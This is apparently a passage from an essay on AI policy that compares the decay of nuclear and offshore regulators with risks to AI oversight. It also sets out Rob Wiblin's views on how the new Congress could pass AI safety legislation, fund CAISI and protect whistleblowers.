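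The concentration of expertise in a few AI companies could weaken oversight or strengthen it. A regulator that borrows its staff and testing tools from those companies may come to share their assumptions. But a small group of companies can also police itself, as the nuclear utilities did through INPO, and AI companies may likewise fear being blamed for one another's accidents. However, they compete much more directly than the utilities did, and they have no regulator like the NRC to back up their self-policing.

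These differences hardly matter for some kinds of decay, because political leaders can change an agency quickly in any industry. A president weakened the NRC's independence within months, though reactor technology was not changing particularly fast. The American and British AI institutes both got new names and narrower remits less than two years after they opened.

The earlier cases therefore seem a better guide to how AI oversight could weaken than to how long it would take. An AI regulator's expertise will probably become outdated faster than an offshore inspector's did, but its funding and independence will depend on elections and budgets, as the older agencies' did.

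### Public opinion and the new Congress

Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and argues for stronger AI regulation. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks that is probably possible, since several Republican senators already want Congress to act.

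A veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would be much harder to overcome. Overriding it would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even united Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

The polling that Wiblin cites suggests that voters of both parties want regulation. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think too slowly. He does not name the pollsters, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

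He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash. But voters can want AI safety rules, as they want environmental protection, without checking how many engineers CAISI employs.

Wiblin suggests that Congress could fund CAISI through a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. The money would help CAISI hire, but a later Congress could cut it. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, which he thinks might attract very large majorities, would probably last longer because only another law could remove them. They would also keep information coming in if CAISI lost staff. Wiblin also wants Congress to question company employees under oath. Hearings cost little, and regular ones, which MMS hardly ever faced, might catch a regulator's decline early.

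Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to build support in Congress. He expects that only another shock at least as large would change Trump's mind or produce a majority big enough to override him. The legislators who took up the subject after such a shock would know less about it than those working on it now, so he wants people to draft good legislation in advance. It would be good to write review dates and secure funding into those drafts, because legislators responding to an emergency are unlikely to think about the regulator's budget ten years later.
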